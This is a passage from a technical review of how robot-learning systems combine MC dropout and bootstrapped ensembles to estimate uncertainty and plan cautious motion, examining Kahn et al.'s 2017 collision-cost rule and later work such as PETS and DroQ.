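MC dropout on any one of the networks would give a standard deviation of 0.5. The first network's mean logit corresponds to a collision probability of 0.08 and the third's to 0.62, but applying dropout to only one of them would not reveal this difference. The standard deviation of the three means alone is 1.31, so adding dropout increases it by only 7% in this example.

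*Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025) applies the same law to a single network with two stages, to find out which stage its dropout variance comes from. To approximate this with less computation, it switches dropout on in one stage at a time. A similar shortcut works for an ensemble. With dropout off, one pass through each network approximates m_b, and the variance of these B outputs approximates the variance between networks.

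Separating the effect of resampling from that of the random starting weights takes more computation. Kahn and colleagues trained one network on each bootstrap sample, so both changed together. Training five networks on each of 50 bootstrap samples would make it possible to separate the two, but would take 250 training runs. RoyChowdhury and Lam (2026), in *Enhancing Statistical-Computational Balance in Uncertainty Quantification of Bagging*, address a similar problem in bagging, which averages many models trained on resampled data. A conventional bootstrap rebuilds the whole set of models for every new resample of the data, so they use only a few of these outer resamples and widen the resulting intervals to compensate. Later studies of neural networks did separate the effects of resampling and starting weights.

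### Why more masks cannot replace more networks

The networks in an ensemble are a small sample of those that the same training procedure could have produced. Let V be the variance of the mean logit across all these possible networks, and let W be the average variance within a network. A robot with B networks has to estimate V from B means. The usual estimate is

S² = Σ (m_b − m̄)² / (B − 1)

Dividing by B − 1 instead of B corrects for measuring the distances from the sample's own average. If the means have a roughly Gaussian distribution, the standard deviation of S², as a fraction of V, is

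√(2 / (B − 1))

The number of masks does not appear in this formula. Even if we knew every m_b exactly, from an unlimited number of masks, the error would remain. The table shows how large it is:

| Networks | Typical error of the estimated variance | Range of 95% of estimates, as multiples of V |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71% | 0.12 to 2.79 |
| 10 | 47% | 0.30 to 2.11 |
| 20 | 32% | 0.47 to 1.73 |
| 50 | 20% | 0.64 to 1.43 |
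| 200 | 10% | 0.81 to 1.21 |

Kahn and colleagues use the standard deviation in their cost function. Its relative error is about half that of the variance, or roughly a third for five networks and a tenth for 50. Both errors grow if a few of the possible networks give very different outputs. For example, if the distribution of outputs has a kurtosis of 9 instead of the Gaussian value of 3, the relative error of the variance for 50 networks doubles to about 40%.

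The average logit has a similar limit. Its variance is V/B + W/(BM), where M is the number of masks per network, so extra masks reduce only the second term.

Lam (2022), in *A Cheap Bootstrap Method for Fast Inference*, measured how using few resamples affects a confidence interval. He simulated 1,000 datasets of 100 points and calculated an interval for a quantile from each, multiplying the bootstrap standard deviation by the usual 1.96. The intervals should have contained the true value 95% of the time, but they did so 67% of the time with two resamples, 86% with five, and 93% with 50.

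Lam's own method measures how far each resampled estimate lies from the estimate on the full dataset, and multiplies the result by a number that depends on how many resamples there are (2.57 for five). With this method, the intervals contained the true value 92% of the time, but were about a third wider on average (0.63 compared with 0.47). Applying it to the robots would require training an extra network on all the data and adjusting for the random starting weights. The interval width would also remain noisy, since its standard deviation with five resamples is about a third of its average, according to Lam's formulas.

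Using few masks causes a separate problem, because each m_b is then only an estimate. The average of M logits from one network still contains W/M of dropout variance, so the expected variance between these averages is V + W/M instead of V. If V is 0.1 and W is 2, two masks per network give an expected variance of 1.1, which is eleven times V. The networks would then appear to disagree strongly, even though most of the variation came from dropout.

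*Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) proves the same two results for a related problem, estimating how much some inputs of a computer simulation contribute to the variance of its output. Its method is to draw values for those inputs (the equivalent of choosing a network) and run the simulation several times for each draw (the equivalent of drawing masks). More runs per draw reduce the bias, while the random error depends mainly on the number of draws.

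Subtracting an estimate of W/M removes the bias. If we treat the six logits in the example as a sample instead of the complete set, we divide by B − 1 = 2 instead of 3, which raises the variance between networks from 1.72 to 2.58. The same correction within each network raises W from 0.25 to 0.5, so W/M is 0.25 and the corrected estimate of V is 2.58 − 0.25 = 2.33. The estimated variance for a new network with a new mask is 2.33 + 0.5 = 2.83, compared with 1.97 for the six logits themselves. With only three networks, however, the formula gives a typical error of 100% for V, so neither number is reliable.

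The simple total used by Kahn and colleagues does not count the dropout variance twice, since the excess in the part between networks makes up for a shortfall in the part within them. If one divides by the number of logits, the expected total is

(1 − 1/B) V + (1 − 1/(BM)) W

For five networks and many masks, this is about 0.8V + W, so the total is slightly too low on average. The random error in estimating V also remains.

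Once there are enough masks, any extra computing power is best used to train more networks. *Computing the variance of a conditional expectation via non-nested Monte Carlo* (Goda, 2016) describes an estimator that makes the correction above. The best number of inner samples, here the masks per network, stays below a fixed limit however much computing power is available. Because each new network also has to be trained, the best number of masks is somewhat larger, but it still has a limit. In the example, raising the number of masks per network from two to infinity would reduce the random error in estimating V by only about 10%.

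### What dropout might still contribute

Dropout could help when a few networks agree by chance. With five networks and Gaussian means, the estimate S² has a 9% chance of being less than a quarter of V. Such an underestimate is dangerous when a planner picks the best-rated of many movements, because it tends to pick those whose risk it has underestimated. The dropout part keeps the total from falling to zero in these cases. It also reduces the total's relative error. If V and W are equal and W is known accurately, the typical error for five networks falls from 71% of V to 35% of the total.

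This benefit requires a large enough W, which depends on the dropout rate. If the weights stay the same in the earlier three-unit example, lowering the rate from 0.5 to 0.2 reduces the variance from 0.375 to 0.24, and lowering it to 0.05 reduces the variance to 0.07. In a layer of 40 units, a rate of 0.05 drops two units on average, and 13% of masks drop none. Kahn and colleagues used the lower dropout rate on the physical robots, where they had the fewest networks and so the most need for a second source of variation. They explained why they used fewer networks there, but not why they used a lower rate.

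Adding dropout can also make the estimate too high. If the bootstrap already gives the right variance on average, V + W exceeds it. This possibility matters most in the simulations, where 50 networks gave a fairly accurate estimate of V. The planner multiplied the standard deviation by a constant chosen by hand, which can correct an estimate that is too high by the same factor everywhere, but not one in which W is large for some images and small for others.

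### The comparison that was missing

Kahn and colleagues varied the weight given to the uncertainty (including a weight of zero), replaced the uncertainty with a constant, and increased the penalty for collisions. These comparisons test whether the combined estimate is useful for choosing a speed. They do not show how much the bootstrap and dropout each contributed, because Kahn and colleagues did not compare the combination with either method alone.

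A direct test would run the same trained networks with dropout on and off at prediction time, and compare both with MC dropout on one network. It should also include an ensemble trained without dropout, because training with dropout changes the networks and could make them disagree less. The methods should use equal computation, since five networks with ten masks each need as many passes per prediction as 50 networks with one mask each.

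Comparing the simulations with the physical tests cannot fill this gap, because the physical tests used fewer networks and a lower dropout rate, as well as a different robot in different surroundings.

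## From uncertainty to cautious action in the 2017 robot experiments

A robot has to collide with things to learn about collisions from its own experience. Kahn and colleagues wanted these collisions to happen at low speed, where they do little damage, and wanted the robot to speed up once its networks had learned from them. Their decision rule raises the estimated probability of a collision when the networks' predictions vary widely, penalizes fast collisions more than slow ones, and picks the movement with the lowest total penalty.

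### The risk-averse collision probability

For one image and one planned sequence of commands, the networks and dropout masks produce a set of logits with mean m and standard deviation s. The usual estimate of the collision probability would be sigmoid(m). Kahn and colleagues replace it with a risk-averse collision probability:

p̃ = sigmoid(m + λs)

The user chooses a constant λ ≥ 0. With λ = 0, the spread has no effect. If the logits have a roughly Gaussian distribution, λ = 1 gives the 84th percentile of the predicted probabilities and λ = 2 gives the 98th, so raising λ means planning for a more pessimistic prediction.

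The six logits in the earlier example have a mean of −1.33 and a standard deviation of 1.40. Their risk-averse probability is 0.21 with λ = 0, 0.52 with λ = 1 and 0.81 with λ = 2.

Setting λ to 0 is slightly too optimistic here. Converting the six logits to probabilities and then averaging them gives 0.28, which is the number a planner would use to minimise the expected cost of collisions. The rule gives 0.28 when λ is about 0.26, so any larger value adds caution beyond the average prediction. Kahn and colleagues used λ = 0 as their baseline, which puts the baseline at a small disadvantage because it understates even the average predicted risk when the networks disagree about a path that looks safe on average.

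### Why the rule uses the spread of the logits

The logits −8 and −4 from the earlier sigmoid example have a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 2. With λ = 2, the rule gives sigmoid(−2) = 0.12. Taking the mean plus two standard deviations of the two probabilities instead would give only 0.027.

The planner would then miss the uncertainty on unfamiliar paths that look safe on average, where detecting it matters most. Adding the spread to the logits also keeps the result between 0 and 1. If the spread were added to the probabilities instead, two predictions of 0 and 1 would give a mean plus two standard deviations of 1.5.

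However, the rule can react to disagreements that hardly matter. Logits of −12 and −6 both correspond to collision probabilities below 0.003, but their standard deviation is 3, so with λ = 3 the rule gives a collision probability of 0.5.

### A collision cost that grows with speed

The cost of a planned sequence is

C = C_task + p̃ · c · v²

where C_task measures how far the robot's velocity is from the desired one, v is its speed, and c is a weight that the user chooses. Since kinetic energy is proportional to v², a collision at 0.1 m/s costs one twenty-fifth as much as one at 0.5 m/s.

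To see how this affects speed, let the desired speed be 0.5 m/s, the task cost the squared difference from it, and c = 4. The planner then minimises

(v − 0.5)² + 4p̃v²

If we hold p̃ fixed and set the derivative with respect to v to zero, the cheapest speed is v = 0.5 / (1 + 4p̃). For the six logits this gives:

| λ | m + λs | Risk-averse probability | Cheapest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.33 | 0.21 | 0.27 m/s |
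| 1 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.16 m/s |
| 2 | 1.48 | 0.81 | 0.12 m/s |

Even when p̃ is 1, the optimal speed is 0.1 m/s, so this robot never stops. That suits a robot that is still learning, because it would gain little new data by standing still.

In practice p̃ also depends on the speed, because the network takes the planned commands as an input. Within a 1.2-second prediction horizon, a robot travels 60 cm at 0.5 m/s but only 14 cm at 0.12 m/s, so a slower robot is usually less likely to reach an obstacle in that time.

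### Choosing a movement

The planner uses receding-horizon control, which means that it plans several steps ahead but carries out only the first:

1. Take a camera image.
2. Compute p̃ and the total cost for every command sequence in a fixed set.
3. Execute the first command of the cheapest sequence.
4. Take a new image and start again.

Kahn and colleagues found that predicting one probability for the whole sequence worked as well as predicting one for each time step.

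The spread can change the robot's direction as well as its speed. Suppose a path to the left has a mean logit of −4 and a standard deviation of 3, while a path to the right has a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. With λ = 0, the left path looks safer, with a collision probability of 0.02 compared with 0.05 for the right path. With λ = 2, the probabilities rise to 0.88 for the left path and 0.12 for the right, so the robot goes right.

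### The simulated quadrotor

Kahn and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), a real one and a radio-controlled car:

| | Simulated quadrotor | Parrot Bebop 2 quadrotor | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed | 0.5 m/s | 1.6 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| Greyscale image | 16 × 16 pixels | 16 × 16 pixels | 32 × 18 pixels |
| Sequences compared | 190 straight | 190 straight | 49 curved |
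| Planning horizon | 1.2 s | 1.5 s | 2 s |
| Bootstrapped networks | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Dropout rate | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Training iterations | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| Runs per iteration | 20 | 5 from each of 4 positions | 5 from each of 4 positions |
| Repeats per setting | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The simulated quadrotor had to fly forward past a single cylinder with a radius of 0.2 m. With λ = 0, it had fast collisions during training but came close to the desired speed by the end. With larger values of λ, it had fewer and slower collisions but learned more slowly, and with the largest values it never reached the best possible performance.

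Five repeats, each with a different random seed, are few for this kind of learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran one algorithm ten times, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) also found a spurious difference between two groups of five runs of the same algorithm (p = 0.031).

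In the simulation, collisions became fewer and slower as λ increased, and this happened at several weights on the collision cost. This pattern is stronger evidence than a single comparison between two values of λ, which would be weak.

### Caution without an uncertainty estimate

Kahn and colleagues tested whether the quadrotor crashed less only because the extra term slowed it everywhere. They replaced λs with a constant, which raised every path's logit by the same amount. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made training no safer and lowered the final performance. A constant of 100 made training much safer but left the quadrotor far from its goal. They concluded that the uncertainty estimate responds to the robot's surroundings and does more than encourage slow flight.

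A large constant works badly because it hides the differences between paths. If flying towards the cylinder has a logit of 2 and turning away has a logit of −6, adding 100 pushes both probabilities so close to 1 that a computer rounds them to the same number. Steering then makes no difference to the estimated risk, so the planner can reduce it only by slowing down.

However, the experiment rules out only the four constants that Kahn and colleagues tried. They tried none between 10 and 100, where the useful ones may lie. A constant of 10 already lifts the probability to at least 0.95 for any mean logit above −7, so raising it to 100 can make a large difference only for logits below that. They found a large difference, which suggests that such logits were common. A constant of 15 or 20 might have slowed the quadrotor on some paths but not others.

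A stricter test would give each image the standard deviation computed for a different image. The average caution would stay the same, but the robot's caution about each image would no longer depend on what that image showed.

Their second control kept λ at 0 and raised the weight c on the collision cost. This did not reduce the number of collisions and had no significant effect on the final performance. This is probably because c multiplies the predicted collision probability, which is close to zero when a network is wrongly confident that a path is clear. At a mean logit of −8, raising c from 4 to 40 in the earlier formula lowers the speed with the lowest cost only from 0.499 to 0.493 m/s. If the logits have a standard deviation of 4, keeping c at 4 and setting λ to 2 lowers that speed to 0.17 m/s.

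Kahn and colleagues ran both controls only in simulation, with 50 networks. *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (McAllister, Kahn and colleagues, 2018), a later study by members of the same group, reports a related comparison on data from a real car. The researchers trained networks on 53,018 short drives in one building and tested them on 29,138 in another. The networks predicted the time until the next collision, and the car asked a human for help if that time, minus a safety margin, was less than two seconds.

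With a single ordinary network, the margin was a constant. With a bootstrapped ensemble or MC dropout, it was a multiple of the standard deviation of the predictions. Larger margins prevent more crashes but leave the car driving itself for less of the time, so the table compares the methods at equal levels of autonomy. It shows the percentage of crashes that each method averted:

| Time driving autonomously | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
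|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, constant margin | 85.3 | 80.0 | 73.9 | 64.9 | 50.7 |
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 89.6 | 86.2 | 81.7 | 75.3 | 65.2 |
| MC dropout with a learned dropout rate | 82.0 | 78.5 | 74.9 | 69.4 | 56.8 |

The ensemble did better than the constant margin at every level of autonomy, especially when the car rarely asked for help. MC dropout did better than the constant margin only at 70% autonomy and above. McAllister and colleagues varied the constant margin over its whole range, which avoids the gap in the 2017 control. However, averaging several networks usually makes the predicted time itself more accurate, which could account for part of the ensemble's advantage. The researchers also used recorded drives and assumed that a human would prevent every crash once asked.

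### The physical quadrotor and the car

The Bebop 2 quadrotor had to fly around one obstacle. Every experiment started from the same six flights by a human pilot, four successful and two ending in a crash. In one example with the full method, the quadrotor flew slowly and hit nothing in the first iteration, flew faster and hit the obstacle in the second, and flew around it at high speed in the third.

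Over five repeats, the quadrotor had substantially fewer collisions with λ = 2 than with λ = 0, especially at high speed. With λ = 2, it also took longer to approach its desired speed and still had not reached it by the end of training.

A pilot took over whenever a crash seemed imminent, to protect the hardware. The algorithm counted each takeover as a collision, so the crash counts depend partly on the pilot's judgement. A pilot has less time to react to a fast quadrotor and may take over earlier, which could inflate the crash count for the faster version.

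The car experiment counted crashes more objectively, because the car was allowed to hit things at full speed and switches on its front registered each impact. The car was a tenth the size of a real one, started with no human demonstrations, and drove on a track with side walls and an obstacle. With λ = 1, it had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s than with λ = 0 and reached a similar speed. At the end of training, both versions completed almost 70% of their runs without a collision.

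Chance could easily produce a difference of 13%. Ten iterations of 20 runs, repeated twice, give 400 runs per setting. If 100 of the 400 runs with λ = 0 ended in a crash above 0.6 m/s, a 13% reduction would leave 87 such crashes with λ = 1. The difference of 13 crashes would have a standard error of about 12 even if all the runs were independent, which they were not, because all the runs in an iteration used the same trained networks.

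The similar success rates are uncertain too. The last iteration had only 40 runs per setting, so a 70% success rate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials of each system.

Small robot studies can still provide some evidence. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives the example of one system that succeeded in 15 of 18 trials and another that succeeded in 11 of 17. If neither system is favoured beforehand, there is an 11% chance that the second is better. By this standard, the car's result slightly favours the method, and the simulation and the Bebop 2 provide the main support.

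In all three experiments, the robot trained and performed in the same surroundings. The results therefore show how the method behaves as the robot gathers data about one place, but not whether the uncertainty would rise again if the robot met a new kind of obstacle after training. The obstacles also stood still, whereas *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (2018) dealt with moving pedestrians.

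### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

Kahn and colleagues suggest two reasons why the Bebop 2 stayed below its desired speed. The method may have settled on a mediocre strategy because it never deliberately looks for better ones, or its uncertainty estimates may have been too high.

These two problems can reinforce each other. The networks have no training data on fast flight until the robot tries it, and the planner avoids fast flight while the estimated uncertainty is high. Bootstrapped DQN avoids this problem because it sometimes acts on an optimistic estimate. Kahn and colleagues propose combining their method with a more careful form of this exploration.

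They also warn that the method depends heavily on accurate uncertainty estimates. If the estimates are too low, the robot may crash catastrophically, and if they are too high, it will always be too timid to do its task well.

With five networks, both errors can occur by chance. Suppose the mean logit is −4, the true standard deviation is 2, and λ is 2. The risk-averse probability should then be 0.5, and the earlier formula gives an optimal speed of 0.17 m/s. A standard deviation estimated from five networks is typically off by about a third. If the estimate is a third too low, the probability is 0.21 and the speed is 0.27 m/s. If it is a third too high, they are 0.79 and 0.12 m/s.

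A recent simulation examined what such errors do to a different kind of planner. Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, sent a wheeled robot down a 40-metre corridor with pedestrians in it. Their planner computes the probability that the robot and a pedestrian will be in the same place, and rejects movements for which it is too high. They deliberately made the planner's uncertainty about the pedestrians' future positions, and about the robot's own position, too small or too large. In the densest crowd, the results were:

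| Uncertainty about pedestrians | Uncertainty about the robot's position | Runs that reached the goal | Average speed | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too small | Too small | 88% | 0.80 m/s | 0.09% |
| Too small | Too large | 47% | 0.80 m/s | 0.04% |
| Too large | Too small | 95% | 0.72 m/s | 1.59% |
| Too large | Too large | 67% | 0.80 m/s | 0.76% |

Overestimating only the uncertainty about pedestrians made the robot slower but helped it reach its goal more often, as Kahn and colleagues would have expected. Overestimating the uncertainty about both the pedestrians and the robot made it faster and less successful. Serfling and colleagues attribute this to probability dilution. When the possible positions of the robot and a pedestrian are spread over a large area, the calculated chance that they meet at any one spot becomes small, so the planner treats the movement as safe.

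The 2017 rule cannot fail in this way because it adds the standard deviation, multiplied by λ, to the mean logit. For any λ above zero, a larger spread therefore always increases the estimated risk. Overestimating the spread makes the robot too slow but never less cautious.

Some newer systems train the variance to be useful for planning. *Model-Based Imitation Learning For Monocular Vision-Based Navigation* by Sharma, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) also describes a planner that uses camera images to compare possible command sequences, but its network predicts the smallest distance to an obstacle along each one, as a mean and a variance. The usual loss for such a network can give a safe path too large a variance, which makes it look dangerous, or an unsafe path too small a variance, which hides the danger. Sharma and colleagues add a penalty for both errors. Their robots collided in 0% to 7%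 of runs across three environments, compared with 23% to 70% for an earlier planner.

Sharma and colleagues also avoid having to learn from crashes. During training, a laser scanner measures the distances to obstacles, which provides labels even for movements the robot never makes. Human demonstrations then determine how much weight the planner gives to collision risk in each scene, which Kahn and colleagues set by hand. But the network still learns to output the variance, an approach Kahn and colleagues rejected, and the added penalty can correct the variance only in situations the training data cover.

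## Avoiding pedestrians in 2018, and later uses in control

Björn Lütjens, Michael Everett and Jonathan How of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology extended the 2017 method to moving obstacles and tested it on observations unlike those in training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, which they presented at a robotics conference in Montreal in May 2019, describes simulations with one robot and one pedestrian.

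### Turning away instead of slowing down

Each network predicts the probability of a collision from the pedestrian's position, velocity and radius, the robot's goal position, and a planned motion. The networks are recurrent, meaning they carry information from one observation to the next, so a prediction can depend on how the pedestrian has moved so far. Lütjens and colleagues trained five networks on resampled data and ran each with 20 dropout masks at a dropout rate of 0.3. The resulting 100 predictions took 32 milliseconds on average on a small cloud server.

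The robot compares 11 motions with different headings and picks the one with the lowest cost:

C = λᵥ · Var(p) + λ_c · p̄ + λ_g · t

Here p̄ and Var(p) are the mean and variance of the predicted collision probabilities, and t is the estimated time to the goal after the motion. At the end of training, the weights λᵥ, λ_c and λ_g are 200, 25 and 2. With these weights, a standard deviation of 0.2 adds 200 × 0.04 = 8 to the cost, as much as raising the mean collision probability by 0.32 or the travel time by four units.

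The 2017 cost function multiplied the risk-averse collision probability by the squared speed, so uncertainty made the robot slow down. Lütjens and colleagues penalise the variance directly, and their robot turns away from the uncertain direction. They chose this because slowing down or stopping is not always safe, for example on a highway or near someone hostile. They also preferred it to switching to a separate safety controller when uncertainty passes a threshold, because such a switch is often abrupt and makes a vehicle hard to predict.

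The new cost has weaknesses that the 2017 rule avoids. It uses the variance of the probabilities, not of the logits, so disagreement about motions that look safe barely affects it. For example, logits of −8 and −4 give a variance of only 0.00008, which adds 0.016 to the cost.

The 2018 rule can also penalize uncertainty more than a certain collision, which has a penalty of 25. If half the predictions for a motion are 0 and half are 1, their variance is 0.25 and their mean is 0.5, so the motion's penalty is 200 × 0.25 + 25 × 0.5 = 62.5. With equal travel times, the planner would choose the certain collision, even if only one prediction in seven were 1. Usually another heading is better than both. The 2017 rule can't do this at a given speed, because its risk-averse probability never exceeds 1.

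### A variance weight that starts below zero

Kahn and colleagues had suspected that their quadrotor stayed too slow because it never looked for better strategies. Lütjens and colleagues were similarly concerned that a robot that avoids uncertainty from the start rarely finds the best strategy, and that averaging over many predictions makes its actions even less varied. They therefore start the weight λᵥ at −50,000 and increase it linearly to 200. While the weight is negative, uncertainty lowers the cost, so the robot seeks it out.

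When the weight is −50,000, a standard deviation slightly above 0.02 cancels the penalty for a collision that is certain to happen. The weight rises by 50,000 to reach zero and by only 200 after that, so it is negative for 99.6% of the increase. The robot explores during that time and becomes cautious only at the end. This is acceptable in a simulator, where crashes do no damage, but it is the opposite of what Kahn and colleagues wanted from a real quadrotor.

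To test the schedule, Lütjens and colleagues placed a static obstacle between the robot and its goal. Early in training the collision predictions are uninformative, so the travel-time term drives the robot straight at the obstacle. When the obstacle was far from the start, robots learned to avoid almost all collisions with either a constant or a rising weight. When it was close, 80% of runs with the constant weight ended in a collision, because the robot never tried the detours that could have taught it to avoid the obstacle. The rising weight led to fewer collisions on average over five training sessions.

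### Uncertainty when the observations change

Lütjens and colleagues then altered the robot's observations of the pedestrian in four ways that it had not encountered in training. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 (in metres for position and metres per second for velocity), dropped 20% of the observations at random, or hid the pedestrian's velocity or position. Their measure of uncertainty is the sum of the variances for the 11 motions. Dividing by 11 gives the average variance for one motion, and the square root of that gives a typical standard deviation:

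| Observations | Sum over 11 motions | Average variance | Typical standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.363 | 0.033 | 0.18 |
| Added noise | 0.820 | 0.075 | 0.27 |
| Velocity hidden | 1.37 | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| 20% dropped | 1.93 | 0.175 | 0.42 |
| Position hidden | 2.41 | 0.219 | 0.47 |

Uncertainty rose in all four cases, and each increase was much larger than the variation between measurements (the standard deviations of the sums were between 0.03 and 0.13).

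The variance of a set of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most about 0.25, reached when half are 0 and half are 1. The variances of the 11 motions therefore add up to at most about 2.75, and 2.41 is 88% of that. A sum this high requires most individual predictions to lie near 0 or 1, so single passes gave confident predictions that contradicted one another. At least ten of the 11 motions must be uncertain, because nine at the maximum would add up to only 2.25. The estimate then indicates a problem but gives the planner little help in choosing a direction, which is reasonable when the robot can't locate the pedestrian.

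For comparison, they trained a robot with λᵥ set to zero. The two robots collided about equally often when the observations were like those in training. The uncertainty-aware robot collided less often when noise was added, when velocity was hidden and when position was hidden. When observations were dropped, the robots' collision rates differed little, even though the uncertainty was the second highest in the table. The robot with λᵥ = 0 did take longer to reach its goal in that test.

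The robot trained with λᵥ = 0 was not cautious at the end of training, but it had also skipped the exploration phase, so its networks learned from different experience. Setting λᵥ to zero in the uncertainty-aware robot after training would have isolated the effect of caution. Like Kahn and colleagues, Lütjens and colleagues did not compare the combined estimate with the bootstrap or dropout alone.

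### Pedestrians who do not cooperate

The simulated pedestrians in training followed a rule that made both parties share the work of avoiding each other. Lütjens and colleagues motivated their study with the danger of meeting someone uncooperative, for example on a personal vehicle. When they tested the robot with uncooperative pedestrians, the uncertainty did not rise significantly.

They suggest that the behaviour may not have been new to the networks, because a cooperative pedestrian who is still far away also walks in a straight line. The networks could then generalise to a situation that people would call unfamiliar. Alternatively, they suggest that dropout may have been overconfident, as Osband and colleagues had found.

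Low uncertainty was correct if the collision probabilities remained accurate for uncooperative pedestrians, and a failure otherwise. The prediction errors could help to decide which it was, but Lütjens and colleagues do not report them.

However, dropout is probably not the whole explanation. Disagreement between the five bootstrapped networks adds to the total variance separately, so an overconfident dropout estimate cannot hide it. If the total did not rise, this disagreement did not rise either, unless the dropout part fell.

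Nayak and Eskandarian (2025), in *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and constrained trajectory optimisation*, call this work seminal but use a deep ensemble of three networks without dropout. The networks predict each pedestrian's path and its variance, and the planner keeps the robot out of an ellipse that grows with the predicted standard deviation. In one simulated comparison, the robot hit a pedestrian when the planner ignored this uncertainty. When the planner included it, the robot stayed at least 0.92 metres away and took 20 seconds instead of 17.2. Since the ellipse depends on the total variance, the result does not show how much the disagreement between networks contributed.

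### Averaging over imagined futures

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, took up the bootstrap more readily than dropout. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, introduced PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), which has no dropout. Its networks predict how the robot's state will change, and a separate formula gives the reward for each state and action. The method works as follows:

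1. Train five networks on bootstrap samples of past experience. Each takes a state and an action, and outputs a mean and a variance for the next state.
2. To evaluate a planned sequence of actions, make 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and assign each to one of the networks.
3. At every step, draw each particle's next state from its network's prediction.
4. Average the total reward over the particles, and carry out the first action of the best sequence.

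The planner neither penalises nor rewards disagreement itself, but disagreement can still affect its choice by changing the average predicted reward. Suppose four networks predict a reward of 10 for a bold move and the fifth predicts a fall with a reward of −100. The average is −12, so the planner prefers a safe move worth 5. If all five predicted slightly different rewards around 10, the spread would not affect the choice. Chua and colleagues note that disagreement would be useful for directing exploration but leave that to future work.

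PETS learned to control a simulated two-legged runner with an eighth of the experience needed by a leading method that had no predictive model. When Chua and colleagues removed parts of the model, a single network with a variance output generally did better than an ensemble of networks without one, so the ensemble was not the main reason for PETS's advantage. The full combination did best on three of the four tasks.

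According to *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026), ensembles of this kind have been particularly successful as models for reinforcement learning. Some later methods explicitly penalise the ensemble's spread. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes one called MOPO, which subtracts a multiple of the ensemble's uncertainty, typically the largest standard deviation among its members, from the reward of each simulated step. This penalty steers the learned behaviour away from states where the model is uncertain.

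In *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Cui and colleagues (2023) add dropout to PETS. They use five networks and draw five dropout masks at the start of each episode, which they keep throughout the episode because drawing new masks at every step made the predictions unstable. Their planner also averages the reward without penalising its spread. It carries the differences between networks and masks forward from step to step but leaves out the predicted noise, which would otherwise grow quickly over a long plan.

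They also replaced the combination with ordinary MC dropout or with a bootstrapped ensemble alone. The table shows the average highest reward on four simulated walking and running tasks, with standard deviations:

| Task | Ensemble with fixed masks | Ordinary MC dropout | Bootstrapped ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 25,094 ± 14,872 | 7,262 ± 370 | 21,583 ± 12,059 |
| Hopper | 3,428 ± 252 | 1,968 ± 325 | 2,395 ± 405 |
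| Ant | 8,420 ± 554 | 930 ± 5 | 844 ± 71 |
| Walker2d | 4,151 ± 242 | 3,418 ± 254 | 3,572 ± 316 |

The combination has the highest average on every task, but each average comes from only three runs, and the HalfCheetah results vary too much to distinguish it from the bootstrapped ensemble. On Ant, the reward also fell to about 900 when Huang and colleagues removed either of two features unrelated to dropout, so the large gap there cannot be credited to dropout alone. A higher reward also does not prove that the uncertainty estimates were better, because dropout reduces overfitting too.

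### Dropout that stabilises learning

Other methods use the spread only during training. A critic is a network that estimates the total future reward of an action, as the network in DQN does. Training moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the critic's own estimate for the next step. Since the program learns to pick actions with high estimates, it tends to pick overestimated ones, and the error feeds back into later estimates. REDQ counters this overestimation with ten critics. At each update, it picks two at random and learns from the lower of their estimates.

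Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the ten critics with two that use dropout, and called the method DroQ. The critics train on the same data, without resampling. If two estimates have the same mean and independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation s, the lower one is on average

s / √π ≈ 0.56s

below the mean. Taking the minimum is therefore a hidden penalty on the spread. It makes the learned values more cautious, which influences the behaviour the program learns, but the program does not consult the spread when it acts.

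DroQ learned about as much as REDQ from the same amount of experience on four simulated tasks, with a fifth of the weights and less than half the computing time per update. A version that evaluated a single dropout critic twice earned less reward, so the small ensemble still mattered. Dropout mattered too, since DroQ ran about as fast as REDQ with three critics and did somewhat better than REDQ with five. Hiraoka and colleagues also added layer normalisation, which rescales the outputs within each layer. Removing either layer normalisation or dropout made the results much worse on the two hardest tasks.

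More recent work often uses dropout in this way:

- *Dexterous Robotic Piano Playing at Scale* (2025) trains simulated robot hands with DroQ, to learn more from limited experience.
- *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) tests caution and dropout separately. Caution based on aleatoric uncertainty removes the overestimates, while dropout in the critic mainly makes training more stable. In one environment, training failed to converge without it.
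- *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) uses the spread over five dropout passes to generate rewards for simulated cars during training. The finished driving program makes one ordinary pass and has no uncertainty estimate.

Dropout's computational advantage has also weakened. *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025) compares ten critics with dropout as a source of uncertainty during training. The ensemble reached a success rate of 0.83 in 2.6 hours, and dropout reached 0.60 in 20.3 hours. The ensemble was faster because a graphics processor ran all ten critics at once, while dropout used 1,000 passes. Far fewer passes might have been enough, since Gal and Ghahramani found that ten gave a reasonable estimate.

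### Systems that still act on the spread

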